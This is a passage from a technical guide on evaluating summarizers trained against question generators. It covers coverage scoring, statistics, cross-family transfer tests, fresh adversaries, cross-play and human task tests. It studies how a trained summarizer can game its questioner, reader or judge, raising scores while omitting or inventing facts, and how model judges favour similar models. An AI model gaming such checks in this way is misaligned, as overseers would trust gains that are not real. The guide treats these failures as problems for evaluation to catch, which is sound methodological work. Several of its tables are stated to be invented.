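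Summaries written under the same limit can still differ in length. With a 100-word limit, the untrained summarizer might stop at 80 words while the trained one learns to use all 100. A fair comparison uses an untrained summarizer instructed to write about as much as the trained one. Average lengths belong next to every coverage score, because most of SummQ's apparent advantage disappeared when its summaries became shorter.

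Scoring longer summaries from the untrained summarizer shows how many words the training saves. In the table, the untrained summarizer rises from 52% at 100 words to 60% at 150. If its score rises linearly between those lengths, it would match the trained summarizer's 57% at about 130 words. Training therefore saves the reader about 30 words, which may or may not be enough to justify it. The saving can be much larger. Jeong and colleagues found that their untrained summarizer scored slightly lower with a limit of 2,000 tokens than the trained one did with 500.

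### Running the reader and marking its answers

The reader needs the same prompt, software and settings in every condition, including settings that seem irrelevant, such as batch size. When Oh and colleagues processed their trivia questions four at a time instead of one at a time, 9,905 of the 11,313 closed-book answers changed, and the word-overlap score fell from 43.5 to 19.4. Many answers ran on because the program stopped generating only when every answer in a batch had reached a stopping point, though padding may also have contributed. If one summarizer had been tested with single questions and another with batches of four, the difference caused by batch size would have been much larger than any effect of training.

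Short answers also need a marker that can recognize a paraphrase. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared two automatic markers with carefully checked labels on 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a string-matching program agreed on 83.8%. A model can therefore do most of the marking, provided that people check a sample and the summarizer's identity is hidden from both the model and the people.

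### Guessing and the option to abstain

The reader should always be able to reply "not enough information". Otherwise, it has to guess when the summary lacks the answer, and some guesses will be right.

Guessing is a serious problem when each question offers four options. A standard remedy is the marking rule that Jeong and colleagues used: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "not enough information" and −1/3 for a wrong answer. A blind guess is right one time in four, so its expected score is

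$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac34\times\left(-\tfrac13\right)=0.$$

With $n$ options the penalty is $1/(n-1)$. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, a simulation of medical examinations, calls this formula scoring.

The rule also corrects the size of the gain. Suppose the summaries supply 52% of the answers before training and 57% after, and the reader guesses blindly on the rest. The reader's raw accuracy would rise from 64% to 67.75%, a gain of only 3.75 points. With the penalty, the expected scores are 52 and 57 again.

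However, the rule removes the expected gain only from blind guesses. A reader that eliminates one wrong option and guesses among the other three is right one time in three, so its expected score is 1/3 − 2/9, or 1/9 of a point. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking methods, describes this as the main criticism of the equivalent rule for true-or-false questions, which dates from 1920. The rule assumes that examinees either know the answer or know nothing, but most are somewhere in between. The closed-book baseline helps because it measures how much the reader can work out from the question and options alone.

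Models differ in how often they abstain. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models under several marking schemes and found that the stronger GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, an open-weight model, often did. The wording of the prompt can affect abstention more than the penalty does. Moon gave small open models questions to answer from memory, with a rule stating how confident they should be before answering. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% left abstention almost unchanged, but adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised it from 20% to 91%. The prompt therefore has to stay fixed, and the results should include abstention rates. If abstention falls after training and wrong answers rise, the reader is attempting more questions without being better informed.

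Short answers are better than multiple choice for the main score. Human questions don't come with options, so someone would have to write three plausible wrong answers for each, and a reader who sees "measles" in a list needs less from the summary than one who has to produce the word. Short answers also make lucky guesses rare, so a wrong answer and an abstention can both score zero, with the number of each reported separately.

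### Why an answer is wrong

Coverage falls short of 100% for several reasons, and omission is only one of them. Suppose that the question is "Which vaccine must staff discard?" and the reader answers "flu" instead of "measles". The cause depends on the summary:

| What the summary contains | Cause of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| "Staff must discard one of the vaccines." | Omission: the reader guessed |
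| "Staff must discard the flu vaccine." | False statement in the summary |
| "The flu vaccine is still usable, but staff must discard the measles vaccine." | Reader's mistake |

To find the cause, a person checks the summary against the question and answer key, without knowing which summarizer wrote it. If the summary gives the right answer, the reader made a mistake. If it gives a conflicting answer, the summary is false. If it does neither, the fact is missing. Abstentions need the same check, because a reader may abstain even when the summary contains the answer.

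These causes can change the meaning of a result. With 1,200 questions, a rise in coverage from 52% to 57% means that the number of wrong answers and abstentions falls from 576 to 516. Here is one invented way in which that could happen:

| Cause | Untrained | Moving probe | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 440 | 392 | −4.0 |
| False statement | 50 | 68 | +1.5 |
| Reader's mistake | 86 | 56 | −2.5 |
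| Total | 576 | 516 | −5.0 |

Omissions fell by four points, not five. Clearer writing prevented some of the reader's mistakes, which is a real benefit but different from omitting less. The trained summarizer also wrote more falsehoods. A trained summarizer could raise coverage by five points without including any more facts.

Checking all 1,092 failures by hand is slow, so evaluators will often have to check a random sample from each version instead. The sample should include questions that both versions missed, since the cause may have changed from an omission to a false statement. A few right answers need checking too, because the reader may have known or guessed them.

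Models don't yet seem reliable enough to do this sorting alone. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary contained a certain fact and the other left it out. The best existing method they tried had an AUROC of 0.640. Given one random summary with the fact and one without, it would rate the one without as more likely to have an omission 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes under a language model. It reached 0.764 to 0.825, but only 0.591 to 0.624 after they adjusted for the effect of rewording alone. The existing methods relied on small models, so a current frontier model would probably do better. It should still have to match people's labels on a sample from the test before it replaces human labelers.

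### Checking the claims that no question touches

The human questions test only part of each summary. If a summary adds that an engineer "found a faulty compressor", which the notice doesn't mention, there may be no question about it, in which case coverage won't fall. A summarizer could therefore increase its coverage while filling its summaries with invented detail.

Checking each claim in a summary against the source can reveal errors that the question score misses. This involves splitting the summary into single statements and marking each one as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or absent from it. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do this for several summarizers of scientific papers. One summarizer, trained to imitate model-written summaries, scored about 7.5 points higher on their questions than the untrained model, but the source contradicted 11.62% of its claims, compared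 with 0.50% of the untrained model's.

The number of false claims matters as well as their share, because training can fit more claims into the same space. In the same check, the source contradicted 1.06% of the claims from Jeong and colleagues' best summarizer. That is only about half a percentage point above 0.50%, but its summaries also held many more claims. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.6 contradicted claims per summary, against 0.2 before training. The acceptable number depends on the use, and the people running the test should set a limit before they see the results.

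### How certain the gain is

Suppose that the test has 150 documents with 8 questions each, and that coverage rises from 52% to 57%. Of the 1,200 questions, 25% change outcome: 180 go from wrong to right and 120 from right to wrong. Let $d$ be 1 for a question that improves, −1 for one that gets worse and 0 for the rest. The mean of $d$ is 0.05, and its variance is 0.25 − 0.05², or 0.2475. The simple standard error of the gain is

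$$\sqrt{0.2475/1200}=0.0144,$$

or 1.44 points.

This calculation pairs the two summarizers' results on each question. Treating the results as coming from two unrelated sets of questions would give 2.03 points. Pairing is more precise because a question that is hard for one summarizer tends to be hard for the other, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing wherever possible because it requires no extra data.

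But 1.44 points is still too small, because the eight questions about a document are not independent. If the trained summarizer happens to keep the sentence about discarding vaccines, several questions may improve together. Miller's remedy is to treat each document as a cluster:

$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(d_{ic}-\bar d)\Bigr)^{2}}.$$

Here $d_{ic}$ is the change on question $i$ of document $c$, $\bar d$ is the mean change and $n$ is the number of questions. If the mean change is 0.05 and three of a document's eight questions improve while one gets worse, the inner sum is 2 − 8 × 0.05 = 1.6, which contributes 1.6² = 2.56. If four improve and four get worse, the inner sum is −0.4, which contributes 0.16. Documents whose questions all move in the same direction therefore increase the error the most.

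A shortcut for planning is to account for clustering by multiplying the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between the changes on any two questions about the same document. This follows from the covariance sum in Mandujano Reyes (2026), *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. With $\rho=0.1$ and $m=8$, the factor is 1.7 and the standard error grows to 1.87 points. The 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.87, or about 1.3 to 8.7 points, so the gain is probably real but could be small.

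The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot should replace it with an estimate. Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error of single models' scores by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 on three public tests. The largest figure came from a reading test with about sixteen questions per passage.

Because the questions are clustered by document, a question about a new document lowers the standard error more than another question about an existing one. Spreading the same 1,200 questions over 300 documents instead of 150 would lower the standard error from 1.87 to 1.64 points. Keeping the 150 documents and doubling the questions to 2,400 would lower it only slightly further, to 1.61.

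The comparison with the fixed-list summarizer is much harder to settle. In the table of controls, the moving probe beats the fixed list by two points. If 20% of questions change outcome between those two versions, the standard error is 1.68 points and the interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3. Miller's sample-size formula, with the same clustering factor, shows that about 830 documents are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference. A smaller test may show that training with questions helped without showing that the questions had to change during training.

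Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes with four equally good models, testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one "significant" difference in 19.2% of runs. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests reduced this to 4.2%. In a summarizer test, researchers can name the two main comparisons in advance, the moving-probe summarizer against the untrained one and against the fixed-list one, and require a p-value below 0.025 for each. The five-point gain would pass, with a p-value of about 0.008.

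The interval above accounts only for the choice of documents and questions. A second training run with a different random seed would give a different summarizer, perhaps with a gain of two points instead of five. Oh and colleagues trained their models ten times to measure this variation. For one difference in exact answers, the interval was 0.15 to 1.56 points with the trained models held fixed, and it widened to −0.04 to 1.73 when the calculation also resampled the training runs. With only one run per version, the result applies to those summarizers and not to the training method.

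Ready-made software should be used with some care. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, offers McNemar's test, which would compare the 180 improvements with the 120 losses but ignore which documents they came from. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired right-or-wrong scores. This interval suits a pilot with one question per document. Small pilots need such methods because the usual intervals are unreliable with few data points, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations.

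### Weighting by importance

A five-point gain may consist mostly of trivia. The raters have already graded each question as essential, supplementary or not relevant, and these grades can serve as weights. Suppose that they count 3, 1 and 0, and that the 60 extra right answers divide like this:

| Grade | Questions | Net extra right answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 400 | 4 | 1.0 |
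| Supplementary | 600 | 44 | 7.3 |
| Not relevant | 200 | 12 | 6.0 |

The weighted gain is (3 × 4 + 44) / (3 × 400 + 600), or 3.1 points. The essential questions improved by only one point, so most of the gain would make little difference to a nurse.

The weight of 3 is arbitrary, so the weights need to be final before scoring, and the score for essential questions should also appear separately. That score is less precise because it uses fewer questions. If a quarter of the 400 essential questions change outcome and the correlation is again 0.1, the interval around the one-point gain runs from about −4 to 6. Detecting changes in essential content therefore requires many more essential questions, and so more documents.

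### Automatic coverage scores

An automatic score, such as the one in *LongSumEval* by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), would avoid most of this work. A language model writes 6 to 12 questions about the source and ranks them by importance. It then tries to answer each question from the summary, and coverage is the share it can answer.

The coverage score counts any answer, right or wrong. A summary that tells staff to discard the flu vaccine would get credit on the question of which vaccine to discard, even if the source names a different one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a separate consistency score to catch such errors. The model writes questions about the summary's statements, answers them from the source, and compares those answers with the summary's.

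Agreement between coverage and human ratings varies a lot. Nguyen and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With the larger of their two models, tau was 0.74 for patents, 0.52 for government reports and 0.26 for Reddit posts. On scientific papers, it was 0.67 with 3 to 6 questions per paper, 0.39 with 9 to 15 and 0.58 with 12 to 18. With only 17 papers, much of that variation may be noise. As with QAEval, even good agreement would not show that the score measures the size of a gain accurately.

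Human evaluators judged that about 92% of the individual questions asked for key information and that 98% could be answered from the source. But they found that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address, so important omissions could go unnoticed. They also found that in 12.5% of the cases where the model replied "no answer," the information was there, so the apparent omission was the model's mistake.

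Nguyen and colleagues also gave the unanswered questions back to the summarizer and had it revise its summaries. Among patent summaries that started with low coverage, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.79. But the same system wrote the questions, gave the feedback and scored the revisions, so a summarizer would achieve this gain by simply answering the listed questions. On scientific papers, the revisions raised coverage from 0.53 to 0.59 but lowered consistency from 0.78 to 0.73, so some of the added content may have been wrong.

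A score like this takes little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, and it can flag a summarizer that has clearly become worse. It can't replace the human questions, because its questions again come from a model.

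## Testing with question generators not used in training

A model not used in training can write a new set of questions almost at once, whereas collecting human questions takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. A summarizer that has really learned to omit less should also score higher on the new questions, while one that has only adapted to its own question generator should lose most of its gain. The test can detect this adaptation and help locate the part of the training loop responsible. It can't show that the summaries serve people better, because models from different families tend to overlook the same things.

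### The transfer table

Take three questioners, A, B and C, from unrelated model families. A team trains three copies of the same summarizer, one against each questioner, and leaves a fourth copy untrained. Each family then tests all four copies on the same new documents, under the same length limit. Within its own test, a family does everything: it writes the questions and answer keys, reads the summaries and marks the answers. The questions come from snapshots saved throughout training and stay fixed for all four summarizers. These coverage scores, in percent, are invented:

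| Summarizer trained with | A's test | B's test | C's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioner | 50 | 62 | 41 |
| Questioner A | **64** | 69 | 47 |
| Questioner B | 56 | **75** | 48 |
| Questioner C | 57 | 68 | **56** |

The raw scores are misleading. Summarizer A gets 64 on its own family's test and 69 on B's, as if it did better with unfamiliar questions. But the untrained summarizer gets 50 and 62 on the same two tests, so B's questions are simply easier. Each column therefore needs the untrained summarizer as its reference. If $S_{ij}$ is the coverage of the summarizer trained with questioner $i$ on family $j$'s test, and $S_{0j}$ is the untrained summarizer's coverage there, the gain is

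$$G_{ij}=S_{ij}-S_{0j}.$$

The own-family gain is $G_{ii}$, and the other-family gain is the average of $G_{ij}$ over the other families.

| Summarizer | Gain on A's test | Gain on B's test | Gain on C's test | Own-family gain | Other-family gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 6 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
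| Average | | | | 14 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Slightly more than half of the average gain depends on using the same family in training and testing. In a complete square table like this one, variations in difficulty cancel out of the average difference, which is 7.5 with or without the reference row. They don't cancel within a row, so using raw scores, the difference for summarizer C would be −6.5 points, which would suggest it hadn't adapted to its questioner at all.

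A team that has trained only one summarizer needs just two rows, for the trained and untrained versions, and can add columns by prompting any model to write questions. The full table requires more training runs, but it shows whether one question generator is unusual.

A difference of less than five points between two gains could easily be chance if each gain has a standard error of 1.87 points, as in the earlier example with 150 documents. The difference would then have a standard error of about 2.6 points, assuming the errors are independent. Models write questions cheaply, so this test can use many more documents than the human one.

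### A transfer table from question answering

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, produced a similar table for models that answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. They paid people to write three sets of questions, each meant to fool a stronger model than the last (BiDAF, BERT, then RoBERTa). They then trained fresh copies of RoBERTa, each on 10,000 questions from one set, and for comparison trained another on 10,000 questions from SQuAD, whose writers had no model to beat. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer.

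| RoBERTa trained on | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 82.8 | 62.8 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 75.1 | 63.6 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 72.1 | 61.6 |

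Compared with the SQuAD row, scores rose by an average of 15.1 points on questions aimed at the same model as the training questions, and by 13.0 points on questions aimed at the other two models, so most of the improvement carried over to the other adversaries. But scores on SQuAD's own questions fell by 2.8 to 10.7 points.

SQuAD is a slightly unfair test, because the reference model had trained on the same kind of question. Natural Questions, a collection of people's search queries, gives neither side an advantage, and the changes on it were +4.1, +0.8 and −1.2 points. A 13-point gain against other adversaries therefore came with little or no improvement on questions people had asked for their own reasons.

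People wrote all the questions in this experiment, and only the model they had to beat varied, so the three collections were probably more alike than questions from three model families would be. The loss on ordinary questions was also avoidable. When Bartolo and colleagues added each adversarial collection to the whole SQuAD training set, RoBERTa scored 86.5 to 86.7 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 without the additions.

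### Replacing one part at a time

The own-family gain in the invented table could exceed the other-family gain because the summarizer adapted to how family A wrote the questions and keys, read the summaries or marked the answers. To separate these effects, evaluators can start with A's complete test and replace one part at a time with its counterpart from family B. They need to rescore both the trained and the untrained summarizer after each replacement, because it also changes how hard the test is.

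Suppose this produces the following gains for summarizer A:

| What comes from family B | Gain in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.0 | |
| The questions | 10.0 | −4.0 |
| The answer keys | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| The reader | 11.5 | −2.5 |
| The judge, which marks the answers | 13.5 | −0.5 |
| The answer keys and the reader | 11.5 | −2.5 |
| Everything | 7.0 | −7.0 |

The test can replace only the questions by having B write them and A answer them from the source to make the answer keys. It can replace only the keys by having B answer A's questions from the source. A person can make the keys instead of B, which is better for a small sample because B may repeat A's mistakes.

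Replacing the four parts one at a time removes nine points in total, but replacing them all at once removes only seven. The totals differ because A's reader gets false credit when it makes the same mistake as A's key. Replacing either the key or the reader removes that false credit, so adding the two effects counts it twice. Evaluators should therefore also replace pairs of parts that could share mistakes.

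In this example, the choice and wording of questions account for four of the seven points, so the remedy would be a different mix of training questions. If replacing the reader had removed most of the gain, the more likely explanation would be that the summarizer had learned to write for that reader.

Choosing a replacement question generator from another company may not be enough. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this reflects real accuracy, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right on 71%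 of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Their similarity measure can help with choosing the parts. For two models that each pick one answer, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they pick the same option and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. With four options and two models that are each right 80% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.653. If the models agree on 75% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.28. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

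A judge with an answer key has less room for favouritism than the judges in this study. It is still sensible to choose a judge with a low $\kappa$ relative to the reader, whose answers it marks, and a reader with a low $\kappa$ relative to the model that wrote the keys.

### Training a fresh questioner

A question generator from another model family has not been trained against the finished summarizer, so it may miss weaknesses that one trained to find them would expose. A stronger test is to freeze the summarizer and train a new question generator against it from scratch.

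Elazar and Goldberg showed the need for this in a different setting. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), they trained a network to encode tweets as lists of numbers from which a classifier could predict sentiment. They also wanted to keep the writer's race out of the numbers, using dialect as a proxy for race. They trained an adversary to predict race from the numbers while training the network to make it fail. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the information seemed to be gone.

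Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data. It predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a classifier trained on a network without adversarial training. The adversarial training had therefore removed more than half of the recoverable signal, though judging by the adversary's score it appeared to have removed all of it. On tweets not used to train the network, the new classifier reached 59.7%. In three other combinations of task and personal attribute, new classifiers were right between 57.3% and 63.1% of the time, where the training adversaries had been close to chance. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" without an outside check.

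Using several adversaries helped but didn't solve the problem. With five at once, the new classifier's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. Larger adversaries had mixed effects, and periodically resetting the adversary didn't improve results further.

These were small networks, and their adversary looked for information that should have been absent, whereas a question generator looks for information that should be present. But in both cases, when a training adversary stops succeeding, either nothing remains to find or that adversary can no longer find it. Testing with a new adversary can help show which is true.

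For a summarizer, the fresh questioner should start from a base model that took no part in training. It gets the same reward and validity check as the original questioner and at least as many updates, on documents set aside for this purpose. It then writes fixed questions about the test documents. The untrained summarizer needs its own fresh questioner, because practice will lower any summarizer's score. Both summarizers then answer both sets of questions, through the same reader. In this invented example, the figures are coverage in percent:

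| Questions from a fresh questioner trained against | Untrained summarizer | Trained summarizer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained summarizer | 38 | 58 | +20 |
| The trained summarizer | 49 | 45 | −4 |

Neither row is a fair test by itself, because each question generator has been trained to target one particular summarizer's omissions. Bartolo and colleagues measured how large this kind of bias can be. In the set of questions collected against BERT, they kept only those it failed, so it got none exactly right. New copies of BERT, trained on the same data with different random seeds, got 19.7% exactly right on average. These copies had no extra training and scored higher only because their mistakes were slightly different.

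Averaging the two rows gives a gain of eight points, well below the 14 points on family A's own test. The average is a fairer figure if the biases are about equal. Reading the second row question by question can also reveal facts that the untrained summarizer kept and the trained one drops. With the refrigerator notice, these might include the instruction to log the backup unit's temperature.

A single fresh questioner may happen to be bad at finding omissions, so the test should use several, with different seeds and base models. They would still all share the limits of their reward. If the validity check rejects most questions about implications, a fresh questioner earns as little reward for asking them as the old one did. At least one questioner should therefore be trained with a different validity check.

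### Exchanging partners between training runs

Research on cooperative games offers a test that needs fewer resources, called cross-play. Suppose two players must each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. Two programs that practise together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. In cross-play, they are paired with partners from other practice sessions, so they will usually pull different levers and score nothing. A player expecting a stranger should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

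Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found the same problem in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 versions of each program, with different random seeds and network designs, and then swapped partners between versions.

| Training method | With its training partner | With partners from other runs |
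|---|---|---|
| Basic self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with card colours shuffled separately for each player | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners were almost identical, so they did not show which programs had developed private conventions. One program used a hint about a colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Shuffling the colours made such conventions harder to form.

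The team can run the same test on a summarizer by repeating its training with another seed. It then pairs the summarizer from one run with the questioner and reader from the other, and again measures the gain over the untrained summarizer. A large drop in this gain would mean that the models in each run had adapted to one another. The drop will probably be smaller than in Hanabi, because summarizers start from ordinary language.

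Different seeds may be enough for this purpose. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested the colour-shuffling method, called Other-Play, in another cooperative game, varying details of the code and network as well as the seed. Programs scored 4.89 on average when paired with a different seed of the same implementation, and 4.85 when paired with a different implementation. This result covers only one method in one game, and all the programs still used the same basic recipe. Three of the eight seeds for one implementation were also clearly weaker than the rest, so a single repeat run could be misleading.

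A program that plays well with partners from other training runs may still play poorly with people. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play with two of the programs. A self-play program that averaged 20.99 with partners from other seeds scored only 9.15 with people, while the Other-Play program scored 15.75. The players weren't experts, which probably lowered both scores, but the same people played with both programs.

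### Adversarial questions and ordinary questions

Researchers have also tested whether training question-answering models on adversarial questions helps them answer ordinary ones. The models date from 2018 to 2020 and were far weaker than today's, but the experiments compare different kinds of training questions unusually carefully.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to two ways of writing questions about the same passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, and others simply wrote questions. On earlier collections of adversarial questions, RoBERTa got 6.2 to 9.3 percentage points more exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. But ordinary questions were usually the better training material for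 12 other question collections. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten points on six.

Selecting only the successful questions for training lowered accuracy further. A new copy of BERT trained on questions that had fooled BERT got 42.6% of SQuAD questions exactly right, compared with 51.9% after training on a random sample of the same writers' questions, including failed attempts, and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions. A question generator's reward also selects for successful questions.

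The bonus also changed what people asked. Among 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the same number of questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at dates and people, so the writers asked about other things. An adaptive questioner is supposed to shift in this way, and the shift can uncover neglected content, but it also makes the mix of questions less like what people ordinarily ask.

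The best evidence on the other side comes from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), which Bartolo wrote with other colleagues as a follow-up to *Beat the AI*. They trained a model to imitate both SQuAD questions and human-written adversarial ones, then used it to generate about 315,000 new questions. They trained RoBERTa on these first and then on the human questions. In a randomized test, crowdworkers earned a bonus for fooling the model they were assigned, and an expert checked every apparent success. The crowdworkers fooled the new model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained only on the human questions. Adding the generated questions also improved performance on nine of 12 other datasets.

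So adversarial questions from a model can prepare another model for questions that people write. But the main result concerns people who were trying to make the model fail rather than people who wanted to know something. The question-writing model also imitated human examples and did not adapt during training, whereas a summarizer's question generator changes in whatever way raises its reward. The training included ordinary human questions, which may explain why it did not cause the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found. A team training a summarizer could also mix in some human questions, as long as it keeps them out of the test.

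Models that score alike on fixed question sets can still differ in how often people fool them. Adding 1.5 million more model-written questions produced a second model with almost the same scores as the first on the adversarial test sets. On the hardest set, the two models got 58.0 and 57.8. But people fooled the second model 12.3% of the time, against 8.8% for the first.

### Why other model families cannot replace people

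In the earlier invented example with four types of question, the own-family gain was 13.8 points and the human-question gain was 6.6. Suppose two other model families have the same habits as the training questioner. The other-family gain would also be 13.8 points, so the transfer table would show no difference between families, even though the gain on human questions would be less than half as large.

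Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, which makes a result like this plausible. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared each model only with those from other developers and adjusted for accuracy. If frontier models follow this trend, the best candidates for an independent test are also the most likely to share a blind spot.

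Models from different companies can be even more closely related. Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two. A team that trained with one and tested with the other would have thought the test was independent. Measuring agreement between models on a few hundred audited questions would catch a case like this.

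These studies measured mistakes in answering, which most directly affect answer keys and readers. Models may be just as uniform in what they write. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) had five open models think of unusual uses for an object, list unrelated words, and write Harry Potter fan fiction. They converted every response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A human response counted as covered if any model response fell within a set distance of it.

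| Task | Share of human responses covered by models | Share covered by an equally large sample of other people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 |

On average, at least 94% of the models' responses fell within the range of human responses, but they clustered around the most typical ones and missed the unusual ones. Each model added to the pool increased coverage by less than the one before, and the pool never covered as much as a single human sample, even when it contained many more responses.

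If this also holds for questions, five families together might keep asking what a typical reader asks and still miss the nurse's unusual concern. That would limit what pooling can do, even though Yuan and colleagues found that it removed most of the self-bias in their tests. The gap may be narrower for questions, because the models in the creative tasks were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters) and a document restricts what anyone can ask about it. Even in peer review, where documents set the subject, *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found that a Gemma model's questions were more often about mechanisms and assumptions, while human reviewers asked more about specific tasks and improvements.

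A team can measure the gap between human and model questions on its own documents. It splits the human question writers into two equal groups and counts how many of the first group's questions are answered by the same fact as a question from the second group. It then repeats the count, replacing the second group's questions with the same number of model questions. If people cover 80% of one another's questions and the pooled models cover 50%, the gain measured with generators from other model families leaves out much of what people ask. The unmatched questions also show which kinds of question the models' set lacks.

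Tests with other families of question generators are most useful for rejecting a summarizer before anyone pays for human questions. If the gain disappears with every other family, the summarizer has probably learned little more than which questions its training generator tends to produce. A gain that persists must still hold up on human questions. One family should stay unused until the final test, because a family used to choose between checkpoints has become part of the training process.

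## Testing whether people and agents can use the summaries

The new summaries may score higher on questions written independently by people without helping anyone work better. In a task test, people or software agents use a summary to make a decision or finish a piece of work, and the evaluator checks the result.

For the refrigerator notice, the task might be to sort the clinic's stock. A nurse who gets draft A, which omits the measles vaccine, may later give a child a spoiled dose. Draft B omits the time of the move, 7 a.m., which makes no difference to this task. Because a task weights each omission by its consequences, it needs no importance ratings. It can also reveal omissions that no question writer foresaw, since these can still cause mistakes.

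The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of questions did. If nurses only sort vaccines, the test would not reveal that a summary omits the instruction to log the temperature. The tasks should therefore reflect what users do with such documents, and roughly how often they do it.

### Setting up the test

Suppose the documents are forty incident reports, each several pages long, and a nurse has to decide what to do after each one. The test needs four conditions for each report: the untrained summarizer's summary (old), the trained summarizer's summary at the same length (new), the full report, and no text. The last two provide a ceiling and a floor, as they did in the question test.

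A nurse who has seen one version of a report remembers it, so each nurse should get only one. The versions can rotate like this:

| | Reports 1–10 | Reports 11–20 | Reports 21–30 | Reports 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | old | new | full | none |
| Group 2 | new | full | none | old |
| Group 3 | full | none | old | new |
| Group 4 | none | old | new | full |

The evaluator randomly assigns nurses to groups, shuffles the order of the reports, and doesn't tell the nurses which summarizer wrote each summary. Each nurse works equally often with each of the four versions, and every report appears in all four, so a slow nurse or a hard report doesn't give one summarizer an advantage.

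The test should record whether each decision is right, how long it takes, how confident the nurse is, and whether the nurse goes back to the full report. Confidence matters because people who notice a gap can look for the missing fact, while those who don't notice will simply act. Here is an invented result from a test in which nurses with a summary could also open the full report:

| What the nurses got | Right decisions | Wrong but at least 90% sure | Opened the full report | Minutes per report |
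|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 41% | 4% | not offered | 0.6 |
| Old summary | 80% | 6% | 48% | 3.4 |
| New summary | 81% | 6% | 27% | 2.5 |
| Full report | 85% | 5% | | 4.6 |

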